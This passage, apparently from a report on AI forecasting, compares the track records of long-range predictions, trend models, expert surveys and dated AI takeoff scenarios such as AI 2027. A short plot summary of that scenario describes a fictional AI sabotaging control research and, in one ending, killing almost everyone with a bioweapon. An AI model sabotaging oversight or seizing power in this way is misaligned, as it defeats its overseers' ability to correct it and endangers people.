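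Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people without special forecasting skill predict the future. He had the consultancy Arb Research grade predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Among predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. These figures leave out predictions that Arb considered ambiguous or near misses. If those count as failures, the scores fall to 35%, 40% and 28%.

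Asimov's successes include a 1964 prediction that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb's graders had to guess how surprising each prediction was when it was made, which is hard in hindsight. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, often smirked at a claim before realizing it had come true under another name.

Karnofsky calls the three records "fine" and argues that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. Luu accuses him of overstating their accuracy. Arb marked some statements right that Luu wouldn't count as predictions, including a claim that something "may well" happen. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about timing. Arb could clearly judge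 only 18 predictions that were difficult, purely about technology and definitely dated. Eleven were right, but the sample is too small to settle the argument.

A forecaster can also score well by being cautious. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu explains that Caplan usually bets against people who make extreme claims, and that this strategy will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is excellent evidence that he knows which bets to take, but his method would probably give no early warning of a takeoff.

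Open Philanthropy looked for a general verdict on the accuracy of long-range forecasts and didn't find one. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that the existing studies all had serious limitations. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins's study, but found it difficult to learn from too.

### Trends with a known error

Kurzweil's method is especially relevant to a takeoff because he expected progress to accelerate in almost every field. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu notes that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the long-run trend was close to a straight line or slowing.

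Extending a steady trend works much better, and statisticians can estimate how large its errors are likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels and computer chips. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock. They then made forecasts for past years, using only the data available before each forecast, and compared them with what happened. The errors were about as large as the model implied.

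In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* years of data, has a typical error of

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The τ under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/*m* comes from not knowing the underlying rate exactly, and it matters more as the forecast gets longer.

Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 20 years, with shocks that are also about 10%. The typical error of a ten-year forecast is then 0.10 × √15, or 0.39 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% range runs from about half the predicted cost to about twice it. At the ends of that range, the technology is seven or eight years ahead of or behind its trend, so even a consistent trend can leave dates very uncertain.

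The formula also assumes that the cost will keep falling at the same underlying rate. If the cost starts to fall twice as fast just after the forecast, it will typically stay within the 95% range for about five years, and during that time an observer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

In a 2021 study, Jing Meng and colleagues compared past forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with the actual costs. Some forecasts came from experts and others from statistical models based on past trends. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because neither accounted for how new policies and growing markets would change the whole energy sector.

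### The population explosion of 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. As Li and colleagues recount, it fitted two thousand years of data and implied that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In billions of people, with *t* as the year, the formula is

population = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

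The explanation was a feedback loop in which people who communicate can work together to overcome natural obstacles to population growth, and a larger population can overcome more of them. Growth therefore speeds up as the population rises, just as software progress speeds up in the growth equations when *r* is above 1.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
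| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Population stayed above the formula's curve for three decades, until the mid-1990s, but its growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. The rate has since fallen below 1%. Anyone who checked the growth rate could have seen the formula failing within a decade or two of that peak, but the number of people alone showed no sign of trouble for about thirty years.

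In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That didn't happen, and population growth slowed for a reason pessimists hadn't expected, which was that people had fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and have fewer than half as many now. More food and better technology had previously led to more people, but that link weakened when families became richer and chose to have fewer children.

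Two thousand years of data contained almost no information about that choice, because few people had been able to make it before. A similar choice might not slow a takeoff, since a company can run more copies of an AI system whenever it has the computers and expects a profit. But something else missing from today's data could slow it, such as a shortage of useful experiments or an international agreement to stop.

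### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. To estimate how likely a dated takeoff forecast is to be right, someone could start with any of these:

| Reference class | Share right |
| --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu grades them | 7% |
| Expert opinion in Mullins's study | 17% |
| All technology forecasts in Mullins's study | 37% |
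| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication | 80% |

A takeoff forecast partly fits every row, because it is a bold claim about acceleration, usually relies on expert judgement, and concerns computers. Forecasts about advanced AI can't yet form a separate class because, as Sarma and colleagues note, too few have resolved to show how well calibrated the forecasters are.

Every row also leaves out important changes that nobody predicted, because the scoring studies start with predictions and check whether the events happened. A low success rate therefore shows that people who announce a particular revolution are usually wrong about it, but not that revolutions are rare. Wise found that predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change.

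Grading more past forecasts would not remove the disagreement over how far to trust a takeoff forecast, because people also disagree about which past forecasts it resembles. Suppose two people agree that 10% of bold claims about acceleration come true on time, and 50% of forecasts about computing do. One thinks a takeoff forecast is mostly like the bold claims, gives them 80% of the weight, and estimates an 18% chance that it is right. The other gives the computing forecasts 80% of the weight and gets 42%. The choice of group already depends on a view about what drives progress, as Yudkowsky objected when Hanson classed AI with farming and industry.

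## How detailed AI scenarios have scored so far

Most forecasts about advanced AI can't be checked yet, but a few describe the near future in enough detail for people to start. The best known is *AI 2027*, a takeoff scenario with specific dates that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In February 2026 the group calculated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Nine months later it judged that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

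### How the authors settled on 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents impress people but often fail. By early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. Early in 2027 AI comes close to doing all the coding, and China steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI then takes over the rest of the research and becomes superintelligent within about a year.

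OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each result. If the committee votes to race, robots build more robots in 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which works.

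The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 war games and on comments from more than 100 people. They called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. The team chose what it thought most likely for the main points, such as the year, but also had to fill in details that it thought unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

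Choosing the most likely event for every month would have made the story too calm. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, it probably won't happen that month, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events.

The year in the title was roughly the authors' mode, or single most likely year. Their medians were later, which can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecast might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years. Its mode is 2027, but its median is 2029, the year the running total passes 50%.

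Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the AI 2027 project began and 2028 by the time it ended. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggests reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the futures he expected. If the explosion arrives at Kokotajlo's median, events will have moved more slowly than in the story, so a score below 100% isn't by itself evidence against his forecast.

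### The curve behind the dates

The team also published a model of when a company would build a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version started from METR's finding that AI time horizons were growing exponentially. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long a person needs, that it completes 80% of the time. The model extended that growth to the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, then moved the predicted date earlier to account for AI's help with research along the way.

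The authors gave 45% weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value. The table shows how long two curves take to reach a time horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, without accounting for AI's help.

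| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 118 months | 42 months |

On the second curve, an AI whose time horizon is a thousand times shorter reaches the goal only five months later. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal argued that such an odd curve needed strong support and had almost none. METR had published only about a dozen data points, and very different curves fitted them about equally well. On one, the time horizon became infinite by 2030, while on another it had reached only a few months by then. The physicist also showed that the model fitted past data badly when run backwards.

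*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) concedes part of this. The poor fit was largely caused by a bug in how the code estimated AI's growing contribution to research, and fixing it moved the forecast back nine months. The authors also made corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. With Lifland's settings, all the changes together moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

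They stood by the faster-than-exponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the measure compares AI with people. Reaching an infinite horizon with finite effective compute requires growth that at some point becomes faster than any exponential. So if such an AI is possible, the curve must eventually bend upwards. But this argument doesn't show when, and the early forecast depended on the bend having already begun.

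titotal's broader objection was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some assumption about AI. Law school, for example, costs a great deal at first and pays off over a whole career, so anyone who enrols is implicitly betting that AI won't transform the profession too soon. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. Both sides recommend plans that would still work if AI developed very differently from what the planner expected.

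The team replaced the model in December 2025. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, the new AI Futures Model takes in the size of the research staff, the compute available for training and experiments, and the share of coding that AI can do. Another important input is how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model also allows for ideas getting harder to find. It has three stages:

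1. AI takes over coding, until a company could replace all its programmers with an Automated Coder.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The AI is then a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI does all the research. In some simulations this leads to superintelligence within months, and in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

With Lifland's settings, better research taste alone isn't enough for an explosion in the median case, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

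The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding is three to five years later than the old model's. About two years of the five-year shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The old model assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever, even though ideas get harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

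The authors report that they changed their views more because of these modelling changes than because of new evidence. The original dates therefore depended heavily on assumptions that a few months of thought could overturn, which supports much of titotal's complaint. Kokotajlo now expected an Automated Coder in 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085.

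### Grading the first year

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially everything the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. August was four months after publication, so events predicted to take four months took about five, which is about 80% of the predicted pace.

AI Futures Project scored its own predictions in a similar way in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). A score of 1 means a measure moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The table shows some of the comparisons.

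| Measure | In the story | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025, at OpenAI |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |
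| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The miss on SWE-bench was larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the authors made their forecast. They expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies went on to earn.

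The authors judged most of their qualitative claims to be on track. As predicted, for example, agents struggled to become widely used as personal assistants, while coding agents spread quickly. But some of these claims were easy to get right. The authors acknowledge that a long passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true in April 2025.

Other claims were hard to grade. In the story, no later incident is as extreme as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the story excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so the authors couldn't decide how far it counted.

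The 65% figure also depends on how the grader combines the scores. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to combine scores within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. For example, if the seven compute predictions scored 1 and eight predictions in four other categories scored 0.5, the average would be 0.73 across predictions but 0.6 across categories.

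The choice greatly affects the projected dates. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's speed, the same events would take 32 to 51 months, putting them between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they would run from May 2027 to July 2028. The authors then moved their own projection to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected compute and staff to grow more slowly.

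Stretching a scenario's whole timeline by one factor also assumes that if early progress is slower than predicted, later progress will be slowed just as much. But benchmark scores and company valuations in 2025 may be weak evidence of how fast AI-run research would go.

Even a single measure can score differently depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. Coding time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as the steeper curve in the originally published graph, which contained an error. To match the scenario, the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 has to be about three working weeks under the 2025 model, but about a year under the newer model.

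The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average obscured the measure that matters most for a takeoff, how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors had scored that measure at only 17%. They replied that they had since lowered their estimate of AI's contribution in early 2025, so the whole line was lower but its slope was about as expected.

Suppose, for example, that the authors thought AI was speeding up research by 15% at the start of the year and predicted 30% by the end. They later conclude that the true figures were 0% and 15%. The speedup rose by 15 percentage points, as they predicted, but it only reached their original starting point, so measured from there it shows no progress. Overestimating the starting point is still an error, because everything that depends on AI's help will come later than predicted, but the error is much smaller than a score near zero suggests.

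Progress then looked faster, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

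In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from 65% may have come from dropping some old predictions from the grading, including their inaccurate ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The story's account of mid-2026 was also wrong in ways that have little to do with speed. In the story, China's government has by then brought its AI companies together in one national effort, and OpenBrain's security can withstand professional criminals and disgruntled employees. In August the authors saw no sign of such a Chinese effort, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security that strong. Their least accurate numerical prediction was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen measured this poorly.

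### Five months ahead

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings about Anthropic to mean a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, a level the story doesn't reach until five months later. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

A rough calculation shows how the same story could be ahead of events in August and behind them in November. If software supplied half of earlier progress, speeding up total progress 1.7-fold requires software progress to be 2.4 times as fast. In the story, it is only 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August, the speedup of research was among the measures furthest behind the story, but METR's estimate put it well ahead. The new evidence did not cover the story's mistakes about China, security or public opinion.

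This verdict depends on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. The story reaches that level in early 2026, so the world would be most of a year behind the story.

Lifland and his co-authors used several methods to estimate what the new evidence implied for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

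| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Trend in how much each added point of capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027, depending on whether AI was already helping a year ago |
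| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff report working with AI | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates fall within a few months of one another, but the methods are far from independent. Nearly all of them rely on evidence about Anthropic, and several rely on self-reports from its staff. If Anthropic's speedup is smaller than METR thinks, or has a cause other than AI, most of the dates will be too early.

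Agreement between forecasting methods had already misled the team once. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder gave basically the same answer, which made him slightly more confident, but a single report changed his forecast three months later.

His forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later. In December 2025, his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2031. In August 2026, it was the end of 2028. By November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

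In February the team had guessed that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. That guess has held up better than most of the team's predicted dates.

### Three other records

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, and that developers would get better answers by spending more compute on each question. He also foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the result surprisingly successful but admit that he got many things wrong. For example, AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. A list of striking successes doesn't show what share of his predictions came true, and the scenario mostly described the kind of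 growth that comes before a takeoff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued it was strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Of eight major predictions in the essay, three were on track by mid-2026, one looked wrong, two were still open, and two were about years that had not begun.

The three successful predictions all extended existing trends. AI models overtook college graduates on tests of knowledge work. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, with more compute and better algorithms each contributing about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Investment exceeded Aschenbrenner's expectations, although AI companies' revenue fell short of his projection.

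Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept a durable lead by guarding their secrets. This prediction looked wrong by mid-2026, when the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. It holds if the essay meant only that the very best models would stay private. Even so, the short lead weakens Aschenbrenner's case for making AI companies' secrets a national-security priority, because secrecy matters less if rivals catch up within months.

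The State of AI Report (2026) provides a longer record. Each annual edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

How graders count partial hits matters most for the latest set. Of ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial and three were misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

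The authors say the common fault in their misses was "timing, more than direction". In 2018 they predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. This also came true, but after the deadline.

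### Is the shape easier to foresee than the pace?

Judging by these records, forecasters seem better at predicting what AI developers will achieve than when they will achieve it. This is partly a result of how predictions are graded, since a prediction with no date has fewer ways to fail than one with a deadline, and a vague prediction has fewer still. It is therefore unsurprising that the AI Futures Project found more of its descriptions than its numbers on track.

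A fairer test would grade the same predictions with and without their deadlines. Mullins did this and found that 56% of predicted events had happened, but only 36% on time. The State of AI Report gives the chip and training-cost forecasts as examples of misses that later came true, but gives no total. Counting those two as successes would raise the share of full hits from 48% to 51%. The gain could be much larger if many of the other 21 misses also came true later.

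Predictions have also been less accurate for politics and finance than for technology. With half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report's predictions scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The AI Futures Project had similar trouble with China. A takeoff depends partly on how governments and investors respond, so a scenario can describe the technology well and still predict events poorly.

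Even the predicted order of technical events has been unreliable. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes able to find serious security flaws at scale in early 2027, after several other advances. Claude Mythos Preview could do this by spring 2026, when the scenario's authors thought overall progress was slower than they had predicted. A government that had used the scenario to decide when to strengthen its computer systems would have started too late.

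Errors in pace are easier to correct when they always run in the same direction. If scenarios were reliably a third too fast, planners could stretch the dates to compensate. The February grading seemed to support doing this, but the November estimate would have badly surprised anyone who did.

Most of these grades also come from the forecasters themselves. They know best what they meant, but they also choose which predictions to grade, which to drop and what counts as partly right. Publishing their reasons lets outsiders dispute the grades, as Second Thoughts did. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, as the group urges them to, missing a milestone in 2027 won't show that the forecast was wrong.

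There are very few independent cases. Kokotajlo was the lead author of two of the three scenarios, and both he and Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI. People also remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because much of it came true. If a hundred people wrote scenarios in 2021 and readers now discuss only the most accurate one, its success is weaker evidence that the method works than it seems.

Nobody can yet test the boldest parts of these scenarios. Until AI takes over most AI research, someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects gradual change will predict many of the same events. Suppose the person expecting an explosion gave the events of 2025 and 2026 a 60% chance, and the person expecting gradual change gave them 50%. Seeing those events would then multiply the odds of an explosion by only 1.2, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 55%. Evidence that AI is already speeding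 up research could distinguish the two views better, which is why the disputed measurements at Anthropic matter. *AI 2027*'s hardest tests begin in early 2027, when the scenario has AI close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding and China stealing the model weights.

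## What surveys, tournaments and expert disagreement show

The scenarios that people have graded came from a few authors, who mostly graded their own work. In a survey or tournament, many people answer the same questions and someone else usually grades the answers. Since 2021, most such groups have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Few of them have forecast how fast a takeoff would go, and people who follow AI closely still disagree about that.

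### Two early tournaments

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly fast progress. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take nearly four years took less than one.

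In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. They argued in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

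Both groups did badly on the AI questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But the institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, including those about other subjects.

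### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A more recent group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain they expected, so a value of 1 means AI progressed exactly as fast as they expected.

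| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
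| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would draw attention to the danger of AI-assisted attacks. Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

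Ajeya Cotra has tested her own forecasts on less standard tasks. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She scored the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
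| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
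| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone is weak evidence for that. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August. If AI's chance of achieving each remaining task was the same every week, her probabilities implied that it would have done 5 × (1 − 0.2^0.6) + 5 × (1 − 0.8^0.6), or about 3.7 of the ten. She counted two as clearly done, one as probably done and one as done in spirit. The weekly chance should rise as AI improves, which would mean fewer tasks expected by August and put four ahead of schedule. But her conclusion depends mainly on how far AI had exceeded her predictions in mathematics, since it was roughly on track in logistics and video.

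She also didn't think she should automatically raise her odds on more extreme events, such as an intelligence explosion within the year. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be unusually good at those.

### How wording moves a date by decades

The largest surveys look much further ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey a year earlier, that date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

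Some respondents instead estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to think of obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task".

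The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers who gave a year for each of several probabilities put a 50% chance on the "every task" milestone within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put the same chance on it within 34. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, which takes several judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A 13-year shift between surveys that used the same wording is therefore more informative than either survey's date.

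Researchers' timelines changed between 2016 and 2023, but their expectations about the pace of progress afterwards hardly did. The median researcher in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the "every task" milestone, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions by then. Both medians were the same in 2016. Respondents also considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right.

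The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts and superforecasters repeatedly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

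These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts' forecast is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, which means the experts' forecast passes 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

The Forecasting Research Institute has made a similar mistake. It presented answers to one of its panel's first questions as probabilities, but respondents had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid would give the same answer as someone who sees a 30% chance that everyone will. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

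The panel has often underestimated short-term progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The same experts expected eight hours by 2030. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 3.1 to 8 hours in about five and a half months.

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, when the panel began that year, its 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.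 Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares such forecasts with events and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### Odds on a sharp acceleration

METR (2025) surveyed 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. This would be a threefold acceleration sustained for two years. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

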